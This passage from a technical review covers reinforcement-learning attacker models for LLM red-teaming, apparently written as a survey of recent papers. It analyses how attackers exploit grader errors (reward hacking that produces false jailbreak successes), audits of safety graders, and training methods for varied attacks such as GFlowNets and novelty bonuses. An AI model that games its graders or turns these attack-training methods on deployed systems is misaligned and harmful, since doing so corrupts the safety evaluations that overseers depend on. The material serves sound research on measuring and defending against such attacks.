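Only 31% of the rewarded attacks are real. The grader classifies 97.9% of the 10,000 attacks correctly, but nearly all its mistakes are among the few it rewards, which are the ones training reinforces.

Training then changes the mix of responses. Suppose 198 of the attacks produce one kind of failed response, and the grader wrongly counts half of those responses as successes, which accounts for half of the 198 false successes. If that kind becomes ten times as common and nothing else changes, the rewarded attacks include 90 real successes and about 1,070 false ones, so the real share drops to 8%. The false-positive rate has risen from 2% to 11%, although the grader is unchanged and its test score is still 94%.

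In practice, real successes also become more common, because they earn reward too. The result depends on whether the attacker learns to produce them faster than it learns to fool the grader. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports that an attack optimised against an imperfect grader still produced more real harm than the method it was built on, after the results were corrected using human labels.

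### Four graders against human labels

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested graders on responses to actual attacks. They used 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and four open target models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They attacked each model in five ways, the simplest of which was to send the request unaltered. GCG and GCG-REINFORCE search automatically for text to add to the request, and GCG-REINFORCE uses a grader's verdicts to guide its search. Best-of-N sends many randomly varied copies of the request, and PAIR has another language model rewrite it repeatedly.

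People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 of the responses, and hired labellers rated the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The ratings measure whether the target model complied, so instructions that would fail in practice can still count as harmful.

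Schwinn and colleagues compared these ratings with the verdicts of Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the main comparison they used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each combination of target and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They looked at three kinds of change that a grader meets in red-teaming:

- A change of attack. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. AUROC is the probability that a harmful response gets a higher score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance, and no choice of threshold can rescue a grader at that level.
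- A change of target. On unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for Gemma 27B. Responses from the smaller targets were slightly harder to grade overall.
- A change of subject. Accuracy varied widely between behaviours. Keeping only the 41 easiest raised the average to 70%, from a starting point that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

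The title overstates what these figures mean for graders in general. Before anyone rated the responses, Schwinn and colleagues discarded every response that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader had scored at 0.5 or below. That removed most of the plain refusals, which any grader handles well. The near-chance accuracy therefore describes how well four other graders separate real successes from false ones among responses that StrongREJECT had already credited. These responses are still the important ones for training, because the attacker learns from the attacks that are credited.

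StrongREJECT also looks worse here than in its developers' tests. Probably 22% of the 6,642 responses it credited as successes were harmful, which would make nearly four in five of those successes false. The paper describes the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, and the paper adds that the number of responses falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5.

Schwinn and colleagues correct a success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision. Best-of-N had the highest reported rate in their main example but the lowest after correction. They show the size of each drop only in a chart. The correction can't add back successes that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it rejected.

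Other audits have found smaller errors. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on defending models that take audio input, people checked 500 verdicts by a language-model grader. They judged 43 of the 226 responses it had called unsafe to be safe, and found only three harmful responses it had missed. The grader tended to flag responses that merely touched on a dangerous subject. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared graders with human votes on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. The dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, while three general chat models used as graders tended instead to miss harmful responses.

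Precision depends on how many attacks succeed, so a grader with a precision above 0.8 isn't necessarily more accurate than one with 0.22. The *SARSteer* grader caught 98% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones. If 1% of 10,000 attacks truly succeeded, a grader with those error rates would credit 98 real successes and about 1,360 false ones, a precision of 7%.

### Errors from sampling and errors from optimisation

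An attack method can collect false successes without learning anything about the grader. If the grader wrongly credits a share f of failed attempts, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the classifier wrongly labels only 0.1% of refusals as successful attacks (f = 0.1%), the chance of at least one false success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000, the most that Best-of-N made for any request. If the published rate counts a request as broken when any attempt succeeds, an attacker that makes enough attempts can be credited with breaking a target that refused every time.

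Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several responses to each request that the grader credits as successful. If the grader's precision is p, the chance that at least one of K credited responses is a real success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At a precision of 0.3, that is 30% for one response, 83% for five and 97% for ten. This holds only if the grader's errors are independent. If it credits ten refusals with the same wording, it probably does so for the same reason each time, so the ten are little better evidence than one.

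Requiring an attack to work more than once is a stricter test, but it also excludes real successes that depended partly on luck. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that this requirement lowered measured success by up to 30 percentage points.

Optimisation raises f itself, so a larger or more careful sample doesn't help. The five methods provide only weak evidence of this. JailJudge did worse on responses to GCG-REINFORCE, which uses a grader's verdicts, than on responses to GCG, but this comparison covers only one grader and one target. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as the attacks were optimised, but the graders' scores didn't rise consistently, which they should have done if the attacks were exploiting the graders. All the rated responses had also passed the StrongREJECT filter, which left little room for harm to increase.

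None of the methods in *A Coin Flip for Safety* changes an attacker model's weights, so the paper is better evidence about sampling than about training. Reinforcement learning has both problems, because the attacker samples thousands of responses and each false success then changes the attacker's weights.

### Omitted content and wrong goals at the bank

The Commonwealth Bank's red-teaming loop has a grader and a trained attacker, and Liu and colleagues describe two ways its attacks received undeserved credit.

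First, the attacker can omit what it was told to include. In one task, the target is a detector of personal data. The training program gives the attacker a particular value, such as a name or a phone number, and the attacker must write a text that contains it without setting off the detector. The less confident the detector is, the higher the reward. The attacker can easily score well by leaving the value out or changing a digit, so that there is nothing for the detector to find. The program therefore checks for the exact value and gives no reward if it is absent, even if the text contains some other person's details.

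The second is credit for the wrong goal, as in the example of the leaked phone number and the missing cake recipe. The bank's grader, Claude Opus 4.8, had instructions to reject such cases but credited some anyway. Liu and colleagues searched its written explanations for signs of this and found 274 suspicious cases. One author then read the goal, success criterion and response in each case and confirmed that all 274 attacks had failed to meet their goal.

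Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability of an answer and writes no text, rejected 223 (81%) of the same false successes. A grader that rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the 81% means little without Jev's rejection rate on other attacks. In a separate test on recorded attacks, Jev rejected 33.5% of those that Opus had counted as successful. The difference between the two rates suggests that Jev can distinguish false successes from real ones, although it still accepted 51 of the false ones.

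### Why agreement is not correctness

Liu and colleagues also tested Laya, a small open model that might replace Opus as the grader. Before any training for the task, Laya agreed with Opus on 52.7% of recorded responses. They then trained it on 48,538 responses that Opus had labelled, after which it agreed with Opus on 92.3% of 6,038 others.

That figure is partly due to the mix of test cases. Laya's reported precision and recall imply that Opus credited a break in only about 21% of the test responses, so a grader that never credited one would have agreed with Opus about 79% of the time. Training did help, raising Laya's AUROC from 0.596 to 0.971.

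The AUROC also measures agreement with Opus's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. Laya learned from labels that included Opus's mistakes, and repeating a mistake counts as agreement. If Opus were right 90% of the time and Laya agreed with it 92.3% of the time, Laya's accuracy could be anywhere from 82.3% (if Laya were wrong in every disagreement) to 97.7% (if Opus were wrong in every disagreement). Running Laya on the 274 false successes would have narrowed this range, but Liu and colleagues report that test only for Jev.

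They acknowledge the limits. All the comparisons use recorded attacks, and they did not train an attacker against either replacement. Only one reviewer confirmed the 274 cases, so nobody knows whether a second would agree. The researchers searched specifically for suspicious cases, so the number doesn't indicate how common wrong-goal credit is. The test responses came from the same training runs as Laya's examples, which makes them easier than responses to a new attacker would be. A grading error also doesn't prove that the attacker learned to exploit it, as Liu and colleagues note.

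### Auditing a grader before and during training

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models against Jev as defenders rather than attackers. The models learned to give safe responses, with a reward equal to one minus the probability of harm. A defender gets a higher reward when the grader misses harm, whereas an attacker gets one when the grader flags harm that isn't there. The audit procedure also works for attackers if these two errors are swapped.

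It has four stages.

1. Before training, the team fixes the wording of the grader's question and a confidence threshold. They chose the lowest threshold at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled examples, which was 0.93.
2. The team runs the grader on human-labelled responses to find out which way it errs.
3. During training, two other graders, which supply no reward, track whether the exploitable error is growing.
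4. People read a sample of responses from the end of training.

In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe but never confidently flagged any of the 1,342 harmless ones. This is a concern for a defender's reward, because the model in training can exploit all of these confident errors. It is encouraging for an attacker's reward, but zero errors in 1,342 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.2%. At that rate, the 9,900 failed attacks in the opening example would produce about 20 false successes, alongside 90 real ones. An attacker whose reward is a probability can also gain from verdicts that are wrong but not confident.

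The third stage needs two measures, because either can mislead on its own. The first is the share of the remaining harm that Jev confidently passes, and the second is the amount of such harm as a percentage of all responses to harmful prompts. In the main run with Llama 3.1 8B, the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54%, while the share rose from 14.3% to 18.1%. The rise in the share looks like reward hacking, but it occurred because the harm that Jev could detect fell faster than the harm it missed. The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, significantly in seven.

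When the researchers converted the same grader's output to pass or fail, missed harm rose in both runs, from 2.41% to 3.93% and from 2.00% to 3.74%. HarmBench's attack success rate on these models still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so anyone who checked only the benchmark would have approved the reward. For an attacker, the equivalent measures would be false successes as a share of rewarded attacks and as a share of all attacks.

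The result can also depend on which grader is used to track missed harm. When the safety classifier WildGuard supplied the reward, missed harm barely changed according to one grader, but rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run according to the other. Most of the responses that accounted for the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The first grader labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

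Human annotators were stricter than the tracking graders about what counts as harm. Of 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and a tracking grader had flagged, only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful". The tracking graders had overestimated Jev's confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. But the two annotators often disagreed (their kappa was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so human labels are also uncertain in the borderline cases where graders fail.

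A team needs to repeat the audit whenever the grader changes. Jev's supplier released a new version during the project, and rescoring all 4,324 offline examples cost $0.14. The two versions gave the same verdict on at least 98% of examples in every dataset. The new version had nearly the same weakness, with 29 confident misses instead of 30.

### Predicting which error the attacker exploits

An audit may find many errors, but training usually exploits only a few of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether those few can be predicted. They studied mathematics graders rather than safety graders. The mathematics graders compare an answer with a reference solution, but some also accept empty answers, such as a single bracket or an unsupported claim to be correct.

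Their prediction multiplies two quantities:

exposure = N × p × FPR

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of them that show a given pattern before training, and FPR is the rate at which the grader wrongly accepts that pattern. Exposure is the number of false rewards that the pattern should earn per step. A pattern that the grader always accepts is harmless if the model never produces it.

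Lyu and colleagues did 36 main training runs with seven graders and 14 patterns, and a pattern took hold in 12 of the runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest starting frequency in only two. A grader's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, a grader that was 97.9% accurate was exploited in all three runs, while one that was 93.3% accurate was exploited in one of three.

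Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original 1.5-billion-parameter model showed any of the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples. In six further runs, they planted just two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions beforehand. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. The experiments are good evidence of which available error gets exploited, but they provide little evidence of how often such errors arise without being planted.

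In red-teaming, the attacker has to get the misleading response out of the target, so p would be the share of attacks that produce it. If 30% of the bank's 48 attacks per round draw a refusal that repeats the request, and the grader wrongly credits 5% of those refusals, the attacker earns an average of 0.72 false rewards per round. If 1% draw garbled text that the grader credits 90% of the time, the attacker earns 0.43. By this measure, the refusals are the more urgent problem, even though the grader's error rate on them is 18 times lower. Nobody has yet tested the prediction on safety graders.

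Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because of how group-based training calculates advantages. In a group of eight responses with a pass/fail reward, a rewarded response gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one, but about 0.35 if seven are rewarded. A false success therefore influences training most when the attacker cannot yet achieve the goal, because the group contains no real successes.

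### What the remedies can and cannot do

Many projects score the finished attacks with a separate grader that wasn't used in training. This can reveal reward hacking, but it doesn't change the training reward, and the two graders often make the same mistakes. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, when it would have missed about three if their errors were independent. In Schwinn and colleagues' data, one grader was 54% accurate overall but 17% accurate on responses that all the others had misjudged. On some behaviours, nearly all the graders agreed on the wrong answer.

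A larger model may also make the same mistakes as the grader it is checking. Lee, Moon and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 ten responses that Jev had confidently passed and a person had labelled harmful. Each model caught one of the ten. Referring only Jev's uncertain verdicts to a stronger grader, the usual way to save money, would have missed all ten.

Human review works better when people read the rewarded attacks than when they read a random selection of all attacks. In the opening example, reviewers would have to read all 10,000 attacks to find every real success, but only the 288 rewarded ones to find every false success. A random sample of the rewarded attacks is enough to estimate precision, the share that are real successes. If precision is 31%, a sample of 100 will usually give an estimate within nine points. Multiplying the reported success rate by this estimate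 removes most of the inflation. Reviewers have to repeat the estimate during training because it goes out of date as the attacker changes. If they read only rewarded attacks, they will also never see the real successes that the grader missed.

For small runs, reviewers could also remove false successes before each update. The bank's loop, for example, produces at most 48 rewarded attacks per round. This review would be impractical for an attacker trained on millions of responses, and the low agreement between Lee, Moon and colleagues' annotators suggests that some of the corrections would be arbitrary.

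Validity checks are easy to run and apply to every attack. Examples are the bank's check for the required value and GPT-Red's filters on attacks that already contain the forbidden content. But somebody must notice a shortcut before writing a check against it, and blocking one shortcut may only expose the next. Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern in each of four runs. In two runs, the rule blocked the first pattern that the model had previously exploited. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300, and then a different pattern took over. In the other two runs, blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change which pattern took over. It makes more sense to rank the known errors by exposure and block several at once.

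Retraining or replacing the grader addresses the cause. Lee, Kim and colleagues switched from a hate-speech classifier to Llama Guard, which stopped their attacker from earning reward for polite refusals. The labels matter more than the amount of training. Laya was trained on 48,538 examples to imitate Opus. A few hundred rewarded attacks, with labels that people had checked and corrected, would have focused on the cases where Opus was wrong. The examples should come from the current attacker and target, since a grader's errors depend on both. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the responses could raise a safety grader's false-negative rate by up to 0.24 on the same dataset.

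Software can automate part of the audit that a retrained grader needs. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool from the research organisation RAND, edits test responses. The score should stay the same if an edit preserves the meaning and change if it doesn't. In its developers' first experiments, none of four graders was reliable throughout, and changes in formatting, wording or length were enough to cause errors.

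The support for each remedy comes from arithmetic, recorded attacks or training in other tasks. A more convincing test would train the same attacker with and without each remedy and have people count the real successes.

### The errors of fixed rules under the same pressure

An attacker can also exploit a fixed reward, because the arithmetic at the start applies to any grader. For example, an attacker trained against a refusal list can learn to elicit gibberish, which contains none of the listed phrases. But because the list is readable, its owner can find and close that gap before training.

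Whether a reward's errors are false positives or false negatives matters more than how many there are. Lyu and colleagues measured true correctness with a program that compares the final answer with the reference. It agreed with a manual check on 195 of 200 responses, and in the other five it rejected correct answers that were in the wrong format. Such errors waste good responses, but a model can't exploit them to raise its reward. A check for a secret PIN has the same advantage, because it may miss a disguised disclosure but will hardly ever count a refusal as a disclosure. An attacker trained with such rules can still overfit to one pattern, though this is more a failure of generalisation than of accuracy.

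Rules lose some of this advantage when an attacker can write the required content in many ways. For the personal-data task, Liu and colleagues compared three ways of checking for the required value, using 800 queries about texts from the attacker. The first converts the text to an image, transcribes it with a text-recognition model and applies a matching rule. The other two query a model directly.

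| Check | Absent values reported as present | Present values reported as absent |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition and matching rule | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Jev | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The matching rule made more errors of both kinds. It rejected almost one in five valid attacks, which is usually harmless in a reward but serious when successes are rare. It also passed twice as many invalid attacks as Jev. The gap was narrower on 1,200 queries adapted from a public dataset, where the rule passed 3.0% of absent values and Jev passed 1.5%.

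## How the form of the reward affects learning speed and the variety of attacks

A reward with no grading errors can still train a poor attacker. If attacks succeed too rarely, the attacker has almost nothing to learn from, and if one attack works well, it may learn to write little else. Both problems depend on how the reward turns a verdict into a number. A sparse reward gives credit only for full success, while a dense reward also gives credit for partial progress.

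### When success is rare

Take a pass/fail reward and an untrained attacker whose attacks work 1% of the time. In a group of 12, the size the Commonwealth Bank used, the chance that every attack fails is

0.99^12 = 0.886

About 89% of groups therefore contain no success. Every attack in them gets a reward of 0, so the attacker learns nothing from them. The other 11% usually contain just one success. That attack gets an advantage of 3.3, and each of the 11 failures gets −0.3.

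| Success rate | Groups of 12 with no success | Groups of 48 with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| 1% | 88.6% | 61.7% |
| 5% | 54.0% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 28.2% | 0.6% |

Larger groups waste fewer updates, but they don't increase the number of successes. At a 1% success rate, 1,200 attacks will contain about 12 successes whether the program divides them into 100 groups or 25.

Differences in difficulty between goals make the problem worse. If the 1% average comes from a 10% success rate on a tenth of the goals and no success on the rest, 93% of groups of 12 contain no successful attack. The attacker then learns only from the easiest goals.

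A dense reward gives the attacker something to learn from in the empty groups. Four failed attacks might score 0.41, 0.43, 0.45 and 0.47 for similarity to a reference answer. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, about as large as those that separate successes from failures. These advantages help the attacker learn if a higher score means that the target came closer to complying. If it means only that the refusal was longer or more on topic, they train the attacker just as strongly to elicit such refusals. Adding 0.1 to the denominator, as the bank's program does, would cut the largest advantage to 0.25, but it would weaken useful differences as much as noise.

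### Continuous similarity against a threshold

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, compared the two kinds of reward on four small open models. Their attacker is a small network rather than a fine-tuned language model. It chooses among five ways of rewriting a jailbreak template, and a helper model does the rewriting. The program then combines the rewritten template with harmful requests from a set of 20 and sends the resulting prompts to the target.

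Both rewards use the cosine similarity between the target's response and a reference answer written by Vicuna, an older open model. The dense reward is the similarity itself, and the sparse reward is 1 if the similarity exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise. An attack counted as successful if the similarity was at least 0.7 and the response contained no refusal words. The table gives success rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs.

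| Target | Unaltered requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8 (1.8–25.6) | 32.4 (26.5–38.2) | 36.8 (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0 (16.3–33.7) | 31.4 (28.8–34.0) | 35.2 (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3 (3.1–29.4) | 63.1 (57.2–69.0) | 46.4 (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8 (28.2–49.3) | 59.2 (54.5–64.0) | 49.4 (47.4–51.3) |

The dense reward did slightly better on both Llama models, but the intervals overlap and the gaps are under 5 percentage points. The sparse reward did better on Qwen3 and Tiny-aya, by 16.7 and 9.8 points, and those intervals do not overlap.

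Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that a sparse reward provides too little feedback on well-defended targets, while the dense reward does worse on easier targets because similarity is a poor proxy for success. Their figures only partly fit this explanation. Unaltered requests succeeded about as rarely on Qwen3 as on the Llama models. The sparse reward also produced a higher average similarity than the dense one on Qwen3 (0.65 against 0.57) and Tiny-aya (0.68 against 0.66), even though the dense reward is the one based on similarity.

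The definitions in the paper's appendix may explain this better. The appendix defines the dense reward as the highest similarity among the requests, divided by the number of steps allowed, whereas the main text describes an average. It defines the sparse reward as the share of requests that pass the threshold without a refusal phrase. If the experiments used these formulas, the sparse reward was almost the same as the published success rate, while the dense reward depended only on the best response.

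The comparison is also a weak test of what happens when attacks rarely succeed, because even at the lowest starting success rate, 13.8%, the chance that 20 independent requests all fail is only about 5%. Success became rarer when Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, another safety classifier, screened both the prompts and the responses, and the dense reward then did better on every target. This agrees with the arithmetic above, but these runs lasted only 10,000 steps, so the dense reward may just have given the attacker a faster start.

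Adding a one-time bonus of 10 or 20 for reaching a set similarity threshold did not improve results on any target. The dense reward already increases with similarity, so the bonus gave the attacker little new information.

All the success rates depend on the similarity measure that supplied the reward. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that some of Vicuna's reference answers may be refusals, which would inflate the rates. The successful attack they print also raises doubts, because the response, to a question about children and firearms, is largely safety advice, such as checking local laws and finding a qualified instructor. Its similarity score was still 0.93, compared with 0.35 for a flat refusal.

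### Partial credit from a weaker target

*AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pass/fail grader and gets partial credit from a second, weaker target. The attacker writes general strategies, another model applies each strategy to specific requests, and Llama Guard 2 labels the responses safe or unsafe. As targets become safer, nearly every label is "safe", so the attacker's training starts to favor the other terms in its reward, such as the one for variety, and it can learn to write varied strategies that don't work.

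The researchers therefore fine-tuned a copy of the target on harmful data until it refused less often, and sent each attack to both models. The reward is

- 0 if the weakened copy resists;
- 1 if the copy gives in but the target resists;
- 2 if both give in.

If 1% of attacks succeed against the target and 20% succeed against the copy, including every attack that works on the target, the share of groups of 12 attacks that provide no training signal falls from 89% to about 7%.

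The attacker may, however, learn attacks that work only on the copy. An attack that always works on the copy and never on the target earns an average of 1. An attack that works on both models 40% of the time, and on neither otherwise, earns 0.8, so training favours the first, even though it never works on the target. Liu, Zhou and colleagues recognise that the choice of copy is crucial. If every attack works on the copy, every attack that fails on the target earns 1, which is no more informative than if they all earned 0. They make a series of progressively weaker copies and look for contradictions, where an attack works on one copy but fails on a weaker one. They choose the last copy before contradictions become much more common.

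They also tested early termination, in which the program gives a penalty and skips the safety check if a strategy repeats earlier ones or the rewritten attack departs from the request. The table shows averages over the ten targets in their ablation. The similarity column compares strategies with one another, so a lower figure means more variety. The last column gives the success rate of a second attack, after the target has been defended against the first.

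| Training method | Success | Similarity | Success after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 18.1% | 0.57 | 14.4% |
| With the weakened copy | 26.0% | 0.60 | 35.6% |
| With early termination | 20.7% | 0.52 | 35.9% |
| With both | 36.0% | 0.50 | 35.9% |

The weakened copy raised the success rate on all ten targets, but by very different amounts. The rate rose from 6.2% to 25.3% on Gemma 2 2B and by only 0.05 percentage points on Llama 3 8B. Easier learning also reduced variety somewhat, as the strategies became more alike on seven of the ten targets. The success rates are higher than a typical strategy would achieve, because they cover only each attacker's 100 best strategies, ranked by their results on the test requests.

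### Why training converges on a few attacks

The objective given at the start of the report shows how strongly training favours the highest-scoring attacks. For a single goal, let r(x) be the average reward of attack x. The attacker maximises

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

Differentiating with respect to each π(x), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

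r(x) − β log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) − β − λ = 0

and solving for π(x) gives the best possible attacker,

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

where Z is the total of the numerators over all attacks. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, state the same result for red-teaming. Training multiplies the starting probability of each attack by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

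With β at 0.02, the bank's value, an attack with a reward of 0.9 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a reward of 0.8, since exp(0.1 / 0.02) ≈ 148. If the starting attacker divides its attempts equally among 11 kinds of attack, ten worth 0.8 and one worth 0.9, the trained attacker uses the last kind 94% of the time, and the other ten almost disappear even though they work nearly as well. This happens even if the extra 0.1 is only a quirk of the grader. With β at 0.1, the ratio would be 2.7 to 1.

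A pass/fail reward preserves the starting proportions only among attacks that succeed equally often. Attacks that always work all get a reward of 1, and therefore the same factor. But r(x) is an average over the target's possible responses, so an attack that works 90% of the time gets 0.9 and one that works 80% of the time gets 0.8. The ratio of their factors is again 148 to 1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the formula that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because every option available to the starting model keeps a probability above zero. The probability does stay above zero, but it can be too small to matter. With β at 0.02, an attack with a reward of 0 keeps a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²² relative to an attack with a reward of 1 that was equally likely under the starting model, so it will almost certainly never be sampled.

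Training can also lose variety that the formula would preserve. Imagine a simplified attacker with one adjustable score per attack. Leaving the penalty aside, the expected update to each score is proportional to

π(x) · ( r(x) − average reward )

Suppose two attacks always work, and the attacker writes the first 2% of the time and the second 1%. The first attack's score rises twice as fast because the attacker tries it twice as often, so its lead grows. The reward doesn't correct this, since a mixture of the two earns no more than either alone.

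*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to the objective and describes the KL penalty as only counteracting the collapse. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so an attack that the attacker writes twice as often gets half the reward each time.

The usual KL penalty only weakly discourages a loss of variety because, as *ARMOR* (2026) explains, it penalises a model for writing text that the starting model would rarely write, but not for abandoning text that the starting model would have written. If an attacker starts with 100 equally common kinds of attack and abandons all but one, the penalty is β log 100, or 0.09 when β is 0.02, so a reward increase of 0.1 outweighs it.

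*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same tendency in very small models that choose each symbol based on the one before it. Training started from eight such models and used a yes/no reward for valid output. In every case, the share of valid output approached 1 while entropy, a measure of randomness, fell towards 0. A model of the same type that stayed much closer to the intended mix of outputs produced valid output only 43% of the time, so models this simple may have to repeat themselves to be reliable.

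Increasing β can also limit learning. In training on mathematics problems, *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a β of 0.04 delayed collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, because the model stayed too close to where it started.

### Sampling in proportion to the reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different aim. It learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward R(x), instead of seeking the highest average reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained their attacker this way by minimising

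loss = ( log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) )²

Here Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all possible attacks. The loss is zero when π(x) equals R(x) / Z. If attacks A and B have equal rewards but the attacker writes A four times as often as B, the loss lowers A's probability and raises B's until they match. A policy-gradient update would raise both probabilities, but would raise A's more often.

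R(x) still determines how varied the attacks are. If R(x) were the starting probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/β), the ideal GFlowNet would match the ideal attacker under the KL penalty, with the same ratio of 148 to 1. Lee, Kim and colleagues chose a reward that favors high scores less strongly. With their β of 0.1, it raises the classifier's score to the tenth power, so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 differ in weight by about 3.2 to 1.

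Using the score itself would reduce the ratio further, to 1.1 to 1, but would leave too many failures. If 1% of the starting attacker's outputs score 0.9 and the rest score 0.01, more than half of the attacks would still be failures, whereas using the tenth power of the score almost eliminates them.

The other term in the reward, each attack's probability under the starting attacker, can outweigh the classifier's score. Lee, Kim and colleagues list three grammatical attacks with nearly identical classifier scores but log-probabilities of −26, −83 and −88. The first gets e^57 times the weight of the second. Reducing this term's influence can make the attacker produce odd text that the classifier mistakenly scores highly.

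Training in two stages avoids this problem. The first stage collects every attack that passes a threshold for both terms. The second stage returns to the original model and trains it to imitate the collected attacks, weighting every attack equally. This second stage takes less than 5% of the training time.

Later work found that GFlowNet attackers can collapse too. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, put much of the blame on the estimate of Z, which is hard to learn when the number of possible attacks is enormous. Their loss compares two attacks at a time, so Z cancels out:

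loss = ( log[ π(x₁) / π(x₂) ] − log[ R(x₁) / R(x₂) ] )²

The disadvantage of comparing rewards in pairs is that each comparison contains the noise from both, so Kwon and colleagues' program ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal. It also withholds the reward from text containing very unlikely tokens, because toxicity classifiers often give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3. Kwon and colleagues report 134 unique attacks with a success rate of 92%, compared with 17 unique attacks for the ordinary GFlowNet.

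### A bonus for novelty

An earlier approach kept ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded the attacker for writing something new. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added three terms to the usual reward and KL penalty. One encourages randomness in the attacker's output. The other two lower the reward for attacks that resemble earlier ones, one by counting shared word sequences and the other by comparing embeddings. A repeated attack therefore earns less reward, even if it works just as well.

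The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. In one task, it extended film reviews to make another GPT-2 model continue them offensively. The extra reward terms made its attacks more varied without reducing their success rate. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the terms also raised the success rate, possibly because the attacker explored more before settling on an approach.

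Hong and colleagues also tested the simpler alternatives. A larger KL penalty increased variety but reduced success, and no value they tried matched the novelty terms on both. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, helped less than the novelty terms. A reward for drawing varied responses from the target, like Casper and colleagues' bonus, also produced less varied attacks than the novelty terms did. A random attacker can still choose from the same small set of attacks, because randomness alone doesn't make it track what it has already tried.

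A novelty bonus can also lead the attacker to new errors in the safety classifier. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, but at least three of the four examples in their main text look harmless. In one, the model responds that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier assigns this response a 94% probability of being toxic.

Hong and colleagues warn that the weight of the novelty bonus needs tuning so that novelty doesn't dominate the reward. The curiosity bonus that Beutel and colleagues tried added little variety.

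### Changing the target so that old attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues discourage repetition without measuring how similar two attacks are. After training the attacker for a while, they fine-tune the target to refuse the attacks found so far. Those attacks then receive almost no reward, so a new attacker, starting from the original weights, has to find others. The program keeps the attacks from every round, and variety levels off after about five rounds. Retraining the target added 78 minutes to a run of 22.5 hours, or about 6%.

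Yun and colleagues combined this method with a GFlowNet and compared it with three other ways of training an attacker, allowing each the same number of reward queries. The attacker had 1.5 billion parameters, and the four targets had between 1.5 and 7 billion. They fine-tuned each target on 1,024 attacks from one method, then tested it against attacks from all four methods. The table gives the attacks' average success rates in percent over the four targets. "PPO with novelty" is a version of Hong and colleagues' method, and REINFORCE has no term for variety.

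| Attacks used to fine-tune the target | REINFORCE | PPO with novelty | GFlowNet | GFlowNet with Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 81.5 | 96.6 | 88.8 |
| REINFORCE | 0.0 | 17.0 | 37.2 | 55.0 |
| PPO with novelty | 13.4 | 0.0 | 39.2 | 48.5 |
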